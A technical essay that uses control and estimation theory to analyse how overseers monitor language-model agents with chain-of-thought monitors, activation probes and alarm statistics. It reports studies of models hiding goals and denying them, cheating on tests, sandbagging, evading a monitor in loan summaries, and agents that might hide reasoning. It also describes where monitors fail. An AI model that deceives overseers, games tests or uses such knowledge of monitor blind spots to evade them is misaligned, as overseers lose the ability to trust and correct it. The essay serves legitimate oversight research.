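The plant's engineer could write F down at once, because each temperature was one of the numbers in the state. For a language model, the corresponding function takes in activations and returns, for example, whether the agent is trying to deceive its overseer. Even with a complete record of the state x, the overseer would still not know F.

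Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing from the activations. Their theorem supports this for information about the input text, because it guarantees that the token window can be reconstructed from the activations. But an intention also depends on what the network does with the text. Two different models given the same transcript have identical token windows, even if only one is planning sabotage. The token window therefore cannot be the state that an overseer needs.

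The activations may also lack a convenient variable for some properties of interest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The search may often produce discovered attacks, and an opponent can learn to expect them, even if nothing in the program represents a discovered attack. They don't think language models work exactly this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause for a detector to find.

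A better target for overseers is functional observability of a few chosen properties. This requires much less than understanding all the activations, and it fits the decisions overseers have to make, such as whether to block an action. But the theory assumes that F, the map from the model's state to those properties, is known. To find F for a trained model, researchers need a definition of each property and a set of cases where they already know its value.

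Some experiments use data generated from a known hidden state, which gives researchers ground truth of a kind that nobody has for an intention. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) generates text while a hidden variable switches between eight states and influences the choice of words. Because the researchers knew the switching rule and the word probabilities, they could calculate how well an ideal observer would track the variable at every token and compare a model against that. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trains small transformers on sequences with four hidden states and varies how much the visible symbols reveal about them. It tests separately whether a state can be read from the activations, whether the readings follow the true dynamics, and whether the state has a causal role in the model, because passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others.

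### The missing labels for intentions

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, which they need to test a detector for strategic deception.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is misleading people strategically or by reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning anything. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably just producing a trained response. It is harder to judge a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch.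 It may have been concealing information on purpose or only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that it would take further investigation to tell.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is deceiving anyone. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also wrote stage directions about its own posture and voice, as if for a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so if the model was playing a part, it may not have been deceiving anyone.

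A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a model from another company, the team found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case the false answer was honest. By contrast, a request to stop role-playing nearly always ended the MASK personas.

All three difficulties stem from a problem of inference. An observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, goals and actions can often work out the third. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, so they can treat its actions as evidence of its beliefs. For a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are unknown. Two different combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same actions in every situation that anyone has examined, just as two cars a kilometre apart can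 give the same speedometer readings. Each car does have a definite position, but Smith and colleagues suggest that for some beliefs there may be no fact of the matter, in which case there would be nothing for a sensor to detect.

Researchers can label a case deceptive when the model's chain of thought contains a plan to mislead someone. But if they label every other case honest, they mislabel any deception the model doesn't write out, and they can't use those labels to test a detector for it. Smith and colleagues still expect that researchers could in principle identify strategic deception in AI systems as biologists have in some animals, by varying the situation and watching what changes.

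### Labelling behaviour instead

A practical response to these problems is to choose properties that people can check, such as whether a coding agent cheated on a test. This concerns the agent's conduct, so a reviewer can look at whether it edited the test, copied the expected answers into its program or searched for the solution online. Reviewers need a written rule for what counts as cheating, but two reviewers with the same rule should mostly agree, and neither needs a theory of what the agent believed.

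Smith and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a target defined by behaviour would be useful and harder to fake, although it would differ from strategic deception. They also suggest measuring whether a model acts differently when a test is more obvious, or whether its statements are false regardless of what it believes.

Unlike biologists, developers can also restore a model to exactly the same state, change one detail and run it again as often as they like. These reruns let them get labels for some hypothetical questions, such as whether the agent would still have edited the test if the prompt had mentioned a reviewer. An intention to avoid detection should affect the answers to many such questions. The labels can mislead, though, because the changed detail may itself lead the model to treat the situation as fiction or as a test.

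For now, these properties are more sensible to design for. An overseer can state what F should return, collect labelled cases and measure how often an estimate is wrong, but cannot yet do any of this for an intention to deceive. However, behavioural labels are weakest in the case that worries safety researchers most. If a capable model behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm, its labels before it acted would be the same as an honest model's.

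## Choosing where to measure

Once overseers have decided what they need to know, they have to choose what to measure. Control engineers call this problem sensor placement. They start with a list of possible sensors and a limit on how many they can install, then look for the set with the best score. The score is usually a function of the observability Gramian, and the best set can depend on which function they use.

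### Adding a second thermometer

The plant's thermometer, C = [1, 0.1], left an error of about 12σ in the worst direction, which was almost entirely the fast vat's temperature. Suppose the operator can add a second thermometer, equally accurate and with independent errors. The Gramians of separate sensors add, so the operator can calculate the effect of each option before buying one. A thermometer that reads the fast vat directly, C = [0, 1], adds 1.33 to the bottom-right entry of W and nothing to the other entries. The smallest eigenvalue of W rises from about 0.007 to 1.34, and the worst error falls from about 12σ to 0.86σ. If σ is half a degree, the worst error falls from about 6 degrees to less than half a degree.

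The operator could also put the new thermometer in the slow vat, C = [1, 0]:

| Second thermometer | Trace | Log-determinant | Smallest eigenvalue | Worst error | Error for the slow vat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.28 | −3.3 | 0.007 | 12σ | 0.60σ |
| In the slow vat | 10.54 | −2.2 | 0.010 | 9.9σ | 0.35σ |
| In the fast vat | 6.61 | 2.0 | 1.34 | 0.86σ | 0.44σ |

The slow vat is the better place to measure if we go by the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. The trace measures the total strength of the signal, and the slow vat's signal is stronger because that vat stays warm for longer. But nearly all of that signal is about a temperature the operator could already estimate well. The trace can even be large when one direction is completely unobservable, which is why *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values* recommends the smallest eigenvalue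 for most applications. The fast vat is also the better place if we go by the log-determinant, which is the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, because doubling a tiny eigenvalue raises it as much as doubling a large one.

The ranking of placements reverses again in the last column. An operator who needs only the slow vat's temperature should put both thermometers there. The best place for a sensor therefore depends on which function of the state someone wants to know.

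### Why greedy selection works for some scores

With two options, the operator can try both on paper. Larger systems have too many combinations. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, study a simplified European power grid with 2,701 possible sites for high-voltage links, and there are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten of them. (The links steer the grid and don't measure it, but the two problems are mathematical mirror images, so the results carry over to sensors.)

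The usual shortcut is greedy selection. The engineer installs the sensor that raises the score most, then the one that raises it most when added to the first, and so on.

Each sensor adds a fixed amount to the trace, whatever other sensors are installed. The engineer can therefore find the set of k sensors with the largest trace by scoring each sensor separately and taking the top k.

The log-determinant has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A sensor never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set within it. To see why, take one new reading of cx(0), where c is a row of numbers like C. It raises the log-determinant by

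log(1 + cW⁻¹cᵀ)

and σ²cW⁻¹cᵀ is the error variance with which the existing sensors already predict that reading. Installing more sensors can only shrink this variance, so it can only shrink the gain. When a score has diminishing returns and never falls as sensors are added, greedy selection is certain to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible improvement. *Connections Between Determinantal Point Processes and Gramians in Control* (2026) recovers the same guarantee for a related way of scoring sets of nodes. The existing sensors must already make the system observable, because otherwise the determinant is zero and has no logarithm.

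Greedy selection usually does much better than 63 percent. Summers and colleagues used it to choose seven sites out of 25 in each of 500 random systems, and its choice always beat at least 99.5 percent of the alternatives.

The smallest eigenvalue has no such guarantee. Suppose the plant starts with no thermometers and the operator can put one in each vat. Either thermometer alone leaves the other vat unobservable and scores zero, but together they score 1.33. The second sensor adds more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns, and a greedy search cannot rank its first choices because both score zero. Summers and colleagues simulated 10,000 random systems and found that greedy selection by the smallest eigenvalue produced a slightly lower smallest eigenvalue, on average, than greedy selection by average error.

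Engineers sometimes pick a score partly because it is convenient. *Where Should Traffic Sensors Be Placed on Highways?* (2021) calls the smallest eigenvalue the worst-case measure of observability but maximizes the trace and the determinant, which are popular and easy to implement in standard software.

### Three places to measure a language model

The overseer of a language-model agent has three main places to measure.

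| Place | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and answers | What the agent did | Why the agent did it | A second language model to read every step |
| CoT | Plans and reasons that the model writes out | Reasoning that the model leaves out or that the monitor can't follow | The same, plus any extra reasoning by the agent |
| Activations | Some facts that appear nowhere in the text | Properties for which nobody has labelled examples | Access to the model and labelled data, but little computing |

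A second sensor is most useful if it makes different errors from the first. Averaging two thermometers with independent errors reduces the typical error from σ to 0.71σ, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it only falls to 0.95σ. An agent's actions, chain of thought and activations all come from one network processing one text, so there is no reason to assume their errors are independent, and researchers have to measure how much information each one adds.

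### Comparing the chain of thought with actions

The broadest comparison of CoT with actions is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments between them, and each evaluation needed cases where the right answer was known. It got them in three ways:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint to a question. By comparing runs with and without the hint, the researchers learn whether it affected the answer. The monitor has to find evidence of that influence.
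- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which one the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use properties of the result that researchers can check reliably, such as whether a coding agent exploited a flaw in its scoring. The monitor has to predict the property from the agent's reasoning or actions.

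Some tests involve cheating, lying, bias or sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user). Neutral tests measure only whether a monitor can follow ordinary reasoning. They will still work if models stop misbehaving in evaluations, but how well they predict real failures is an open question.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating and clears 95 percent of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25.

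*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about g-mean², explains its advantage over the more common F1 score, which combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 depends on how often the agent misbehaves. For the monitor above, F1 is 0.92 if half the runs involve cheating but 0.26 if one in a hundred does. The g-mean² is the same in both cases, so it can be used to compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms will be false in practice.

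Intervention tests must adjust for hinted answers that the model might have given anyway. If the hint raises the rate of that answer from 20 to 80 percent, it accounts for only three quarters of those answers, and the score reflects that ratio. OpenAI leaves out questions where the hint has no effect, because there is nothing to detect. The original paper kept every question with a positive measured effect, but with 30 runs in each condition, many of these effects were due to chance. Late in training, the model mostly stopped deliberately underperforming, which made monitorability appear to fall on the test of whether monitors could spot that behavior.

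Guan and colleagues later fixed this by using 60 percent of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the remaining 40 percent to calculate the score. Late in training, too few questions passed this filter for OpenAI to report a score.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the CoT did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking from other companies. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. When a monitor overseeing OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned for longer, its accuracy improved faster if it could read the CoT than if it saw only the actions.

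Scruples was a clear exception, with very low monitorability. It is a set of anecdotes from people asking whether they had behaved badly. The test adds the user's preferred verdict and measures whether a monitor can tell that this verdict swayed the model.

OpenAI also got more information from the CoT by asking a follow-up question after the model had answered, such as whether it had used the hint. This question, in effect a new input, helped most when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. Monitors gained less when they saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it, so the models revealed less in their replies to the user than in their CoT.

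These results may not carry over to newer models. In two large reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease compared with earlier models.

### The cost of a more monitorable model

A developer can also improve the measurements by deploying a different model. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute ranging over two orders of magnitude, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models with the same average score on three capability tests.

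A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor. This may be because a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning in its activations without writing it down.

The small model needs more computing overall because it writes so many more tokens. A developer could instead use that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, which would make the system somewhat more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the small model a "monitorability tax". In its experiment, the loss of capability was small and the gain in monitorability was much larger.

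The evidence for this trade is thin, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one fell far from the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax might be higher on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter to a customer whose agent has to write several times as much before it acts.

### What probes on activations can add

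Probes first attracted developers because they add little computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a probe only has to combine them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small language model used as a monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with far less computation. It left open whether any safety-critical states can be detected only from activations.

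At least some can. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue that goal and the other had not, so one denial was false and the other true. With the CoT removed, the two transcripts had the same structure and no monitor could have separated them by reading. A probe did so with an AUROC of 99.5 percent. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50 percent.)

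FAR.AI, a safety research organization, trained its probes on up to 152,980 transcripts in which the text alone was enough to tell whether a statement was false. It then tested them on agents with a secret side task. After each tool call, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On SHADE-Arena, a sabotage benchmark, the best probe scored 98.7 percent and the best text monitor 97.7 percent. The gap was larger when both could wrongly flag only 1 percent of innocent steps. The best probe on the largest Qwen model then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began. However, the text monitors saw only the agents' actions, so these results don't show that probes beat monitors that read the chain of thought.

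The hidden-goal results also have exceptions. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to customers on the enterprise tier. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal to those customers, but only 2 percent of its denials to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not have believed it had the goal in the free-tier setting. If so, an overseer who tests a model in the wrong setting could miss a hidden goal even if the probe works.

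A simpler measurement did about as well on these models. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to an admission and to a denial. Across the eight hidden-goal models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 91.3 percent, against 90.8 percent for their main probe.

It is also unclear how much probes benefit from the original activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a malicious instruction had changed a model's answer. One of their two tasks used Scruples, the dataset on which CoT monitoring did badly, and the models wrote no CoT. Some monitors read activations from the original run, while others read activations from the same model processing a copy of the transcript with different wording, formatting or system prompt. In the main comparison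 of four models, monitors with the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but across all tests their advantage over monitors using the best altered copy was at most 0.014.

This fits the earlier finding that text and activations describe the same state when the weights are known. A probe seems to benefit mostly from how the model processes the text, which another run can largely reproduce. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour, because in those cases a small difference between runs could change what the model did.

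*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes facts that the transcript settles from facts about the model's processing, which the transcript may not settle. Activations cannot carry more information about the first kind than the transcript does. Whether a hint caused an answer is a fact of the second kind. A simple probe could find it in the activations, but tools that translate activations into English mostly lost it, and one never mentioned the hint in its explanations. An overseer who can read activations therefore still has to choose a good tool for reading them.

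### Combining probes with text monitors

Anthropic tested whether probes and text monitors make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues built a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give dangerous help despite its safeguards. On about 7,000 attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction, the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with one text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, even though the pair of text classifiers cost more to run. The team chose the combination's weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

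In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The system needed about 40 times less computing than running an earlier text classifier on every exchange. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness.

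Google DeepMind reached a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest, about 8 percent of cases. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the error bars overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

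A good enough probe may not need to be paired with another monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model at every token. When both could flag at most 5 percent of a set of difficult but harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages and a text monitor caught 72.7 percent. With one extra GPU, the probe slowed the model's output by 0.6 percent. The researchers trained it on over a million passages labelled under a detailed policy, and the test labels followed the same policy. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from learning that policy rather than from any advantage of reading activations over text.

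All three systems look for harmful requests or harmful help, which usually leave traces in the text. They are weaker evidence about an agent that hides its reasons, and the errors of a CoT monitor and a probe might be related differently for such an agent.

### Placement by experiment

For a linear system, an engineer can calculate how useful a thermometer would be before buying it. Frontier models have no agreed matrices for their dynamics and measurements (A and C), so developers can't compute an observability Gramian to score possible monitors. They have to build each monitor, run it on labelled cases and compare the results.

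Within the activations, even small changes in which layers and tokens a probe reads can affect its performance. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by reading every layer, and performance fell as they used fewer. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply changes the activations at the affected token, which can break a probe that reads only that position. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so reading slightly later fixes the problem. Reading earlier in the output gives more warning but less accuracy. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), probes needed about half of the CoT to predict reliably whether the final answer would be harmful.

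The best choice also depends on the data. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks buried in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts. Their preferred design, which averages scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average, missed 3 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the harmless prompts.

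Greedy selection has no guarantee here either, because monitors may not have diminishing returns. A report that all tests passed raises no suspicion by itself, and neither does a log containing a failed test. Only a monitor that sees both can detect the lie, just as the two thermometers were of little use until the operator had both. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with jailbreaks. Some attackers had the model answer in riddles that were meaningless without the question. When one classifier read questions and answers together, attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as when separate classifiers read each.

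A developer should therefore measure what each signal adds to the others, as well as how well it does alone. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) does this for agents by comparing a monitor of the visible history, a monitor of the activations and a combination of the two. A developer with three places to measure can test all seven combinations. The labelled cases are a harder limit, because a developer can't use them to measure whether a sensor detects a kind of misconduct they don't include.

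## Inferring the state from the measurements

Even a well-placed sensor's readings contain some error, and the state changes between readings. An estimator combines the readings with a model of the system to keep a running estimate of the state. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the best-known estimator, the Kalman filter, which was soon used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. A monitor that judges an AI agent does a similar task, but without most of what makes the filter reliable.

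### Predict, compare, correct

Take the plant's slow vat on its own, and suppose that draughts now disturb its temperature at random. Its excess over room temperature and the thermometer's readings follow

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

where w is the disturbance, with variance 1, and v is the thermometer's error, with variance R.

Suppose the current estimate is 10 degrees. The vat keeps 90 percent of its excess each minute, so the filter predicts 9 degrees for the next minute. The thermometer then reads 11. The difference of 2 degrees is called the residual, or innovation. The filter multiplies the residual by a fraction K, called the gain, and adds the result to the prediction. If K is 0.6, the new estimate is 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 10.2 degrees.

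To choose K, the filter tracks the variance P of its own error:

P⁻ = 0.81P + 1

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

The first line gives the variance of the prediction's error, which is the old error variance multiplied by 0.81 (0.9², because of the cooling) plus the variance of the new disturbance. The second makes the gain higher when the prediction is less accurate relative to the thermometer. The third gives the error variance that remains after the correction. With R = 1 and no earlier readings, the gain is 0.84 at the first reading, 0.63 at the second and about 0.60 from then on.

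| Thermometer | Steady gain | Remaining variance | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 5.26 | 2.3 degrees |
| Error variance 9 | 0.23 | 2.06 | 1.4 degrees |
| Error variance 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.8 degrees |

An operator who treated every reading from the worse thermometer as the true temperature would have an error variance of 9, which is worse than ignoring the thermometer and assuming the vat is at room temperature. The filter reduces the variance to 2.06 by weighting the readings properly.

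With several state variables, the steps are the same but K becomes the matrix P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹. For nonlinear systems, engineers often use the extended Kalman filter, which makes a linear approximation around the current estimate. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, call this filter ad hoc and warn that it quickly diverges if the system is unobservable.

The variances in the table don't depend on the readings, so an engineer can calculate them in advance. But they are correct only if the model is correct. Suppose someone leaves on a heater that adds one degree a minute, and the filter's model doesn't include it. The filter's calculated variance is still 0.60, but its estimates are now about 0.6 degrees too low on average.

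The residuals show that the heater is on. When the model is right and R = 1, they average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 degrees. With the heater on, they average about 1.6. A single residual of that size is ordinary, but an average of 1.6 over ten readings is more than three standard errors from zero.

### What an AI monitor lacks

Like a state estimator, a monitor infers something hidden from imperfect measurements. Welch and Bishop explain that engineers can usually measure a sensor's noise in advance, but have more trouble determining the size of disturbances to the process, which they can't observe directly. Overseers have a harder version of this problem because, although they can count a monitor's mistakes on labelled cases, they can't give it a trusted model of what the agent will do next.

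Monitors also usually give a verdict, whereas the filter gives an estimate and its variance. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, has monitors judge whether a solution contains misbehaviour, then measures the share of bad cases they miss and of harmless cases they flag. A plain "yes" doesn't show how confident the monitor is, so an overseer can't tell how much weight to give it when combining it with other evidence.

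Asking a monitor for a probability helps only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that misconduct occurs in about 80 percent of the cases the monitor rates at 80 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the evidence on language models' calibration as mixed and points out that a calibrated number can be useless. A monitor that gave every episode the average rate of misconduct would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between episodes.

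*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes the most ambitious of the few complete estimators for AI systems. The estimator would predict a deployed AI's interactions with its environment, compare them with the real ones, and use the difference to update its estimates of three slowly changing risks, from the AI's data, hardware and models. The paper proves guarantees under stated assumptions and works through an illustrative example. However, it doesn't claim that behaviour alone determines how much risk comes from each source. If behaviour doesn't determine this, the three risks are not separately observable, and a better estimator couldn't separate them either.

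### Accumulating evidence over a task

Like the filter, a monitor can carry its estimate forward from one step to the next. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) does this with a hidden state that has two possible values, one for runs that will succeed and one for runs that will fail. At each step, the method adjusts the probability of each value for the chance that the state has changed, then multiplies it by how likely the new observation is under that value.

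If the state can't change during a task, each observation multiplies the odds. Suppose agents cheat in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and a certain kind of step is three times as likely in a cheating run as in an honest one. One such step is weak evidence, but nine of them multiply the odds of cheating by 3⁹, or about 20,000, which raises them from 1 to 9,999 to about 2 to 1. A monitor that scored each step separately would have flagged none of the nine.

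This calculation only works if the nine steps are independent evidence. If the monitor mistakes a harmless script for an attack and the agent runs it nine times, the calculated odds rise as much as they would for nine independent warnings. Someone also has to supply the factor of three. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses a language model's own probability judgements where the true likelihoods are unavailable, and gives those judgements less weight to allow for overconfidence.

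Monitors can also borrow the use of residuals as an alarm. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested this on an agent doing 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of them, and in 64 of those it claimed success. Their monitor includes a predictor, trained only on successful runs, that estimates what the next screenshot should look like. The distance between the predicted and actual screenshots is one of six signals that the monitor adds into a score S(t) at every step. Others include the number of tokens and phrases such as "going in circles". The monitor then accumulates the scores with a method called CUSUM:

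W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + S(t) − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Subtracting 0.5 makes W fall back towards zero in normal conditions, so W builds up only when a departure is sustained. For the vat's residuals, measured in standard deviations, W would rise by about 0.5 per reading with the heater on.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 10 percent of them. The monitor caught 42.3 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, with false alarms in 6.6 percent of successful runs. With the same 10 percent target, an alarm based only on the number of tokens caught 34 percent of failures. The statistical guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, and the monitor was weak on failures that happened quickly and quietly. The team did not test an agent that was trying to avoid detection, which might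 keep its behaviour close to the prediction.

More elaborate statistics don't always help. *E-valuator* (2025) accumulates a monitor's scores in a sequential hypothesis test, which checks after every step whether there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simple rule that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a calibrated threshold. The simple rule was competitive on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, and raised alarms earlier. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between these methods. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs with a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80 percent with a general-purpose one.

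### How much the chain of thought can reveal

No estimator can extract information that the measurements don't contain. The observability Gramian shows how much information a linear system's measurements contain about its state, and researchers can use mutual information to measure how much a chain of thought contains.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certainty has none. The conditional mutual information

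I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought (CoT), O the output and Y a property of interest, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the CoT with one that reads only the prompt. Reading the CoT can't make the ideal monitor less accurate, and it improves accuracy by at most √(2I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information about Y that the CoT adds to the prompt, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound is loose when the CoT adds a lot of information, but it shows that a CoT that adds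 none doesn't help the monitor.

They also prove a lower bound on how much information about Y the CoT must supply for the monitor to reach a given accuracy. If Y's two values are equally likely given only the prompt, the CoT must supply at least 0.12 bits for the monitor to be right 70 percent of the time, 0.53 bits for 90 percent, and 0.92 bits for 99 percent.

A CoT can contain a lot of information about the output without helping the monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove this by splitting the information into two parts:

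I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part concerns the property of interest, and the second concerns everything else about the output. Neither can be negative, so if the CoT has no information about the output, it has none about the property. But all the information may be in the second part. Suppose an agent's CoT reveals only whether the agent will write a program in Python or Java, each equally likely, and the agent cheats half the time in either language. The CoT then contains one bit of information about the output but none about cheating.

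If a model needs its chain of thought (CoT) to solve a task, the CoT must contain information about the output, but that may not be the information the monitor needs. This weakens the argument that a CoT must be monitorable if the model needs it to solve the task.

### Why real monitors fall short

Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's error into two parts. The information gap is the error in predicting the agent's output from its CoT. The elicitation error is the error in judging whether an output has the property. Both are KL divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. If they add up to ε, the real monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal monitor's.

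In the vat, an information gap would be like using the wrong cooling rate, and an elicitation error would be like misjudging which temperatures are dangerous. Developers can reduce information gaps by training the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and outputs. They can reduce elicitation errors by using a more capable monitor or defining misconduct more clearly.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models have little ability to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. If a model developed a private code, so that a reader couldn't understand how its CoT text maps to its behaviour, the information gap could become the larger problem. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor would remove the gap, because the copy has the same probabilities of producing each output. But the copy would still have to judge the outputs honestly, which is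 doubtful if the overseer suspects the model of being deceptive.

The paper also proves that an ideal monitor of outputs is at least as accurate as an ideal monitor of the CoT, and that the difference in accuracy is at most √(2I(Y; O | X, Z)). The difference can be large only if the CoT leaves the output uncertain and the property depends on what the agent then does. For example, a CoT might correctly describe an algorithm, but whether the program crashes might depend on a detail that the agent chooses only when it writes the code. Giving an ideal monitor the activations as well as the CoT never makes it less accurate, and the improvement is limited by what the activations reveal about Y beyond the CoT.

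These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that monitors usually do much better with the CoT than with actions and answers alone. One explanation is that real monitors have limited ability. A monitor may fail to notice that a long program cheats, yet easily understand a sentence in the CoT that states the plan. Anwar and colleagues prove that a real CoT monitor can beat a real output monitor if the CoT makes enough of the information easier to use.

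The other explanation is that some of OpenAI's tests ask about something the output doesn't determine, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The theory's assumption about Y then fails. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of the model's computation or of the model itself. An intention to deceive is one of these, so the theory is most useful for the behavioural properties that overseers can already label. (The paper also uses mutual information as a training reward.)

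### When misconduct is rare

Accuracy is also a poor measure when misconduct is rare. If agents misbehave in 1 of 10,000 episodes, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time. Even a CoT that revealed every case would raise its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Suppose that 100 out of a million episodes involve misconduct, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of misconduct and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest episodes. It catches 90 cases of misconduct and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest episodes. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9 percent.

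The monitor is still useful, because a flagged episode is about 90 times as likely to involve misconduct as an average one. But an alarm isn't enough evidence to accuse an agent, and someone has to review about 10,000 flagged episodes to find the 90 real cases. Half the alarms would be real only if the monitor flagged about 1 in 11,000 honest episodes.

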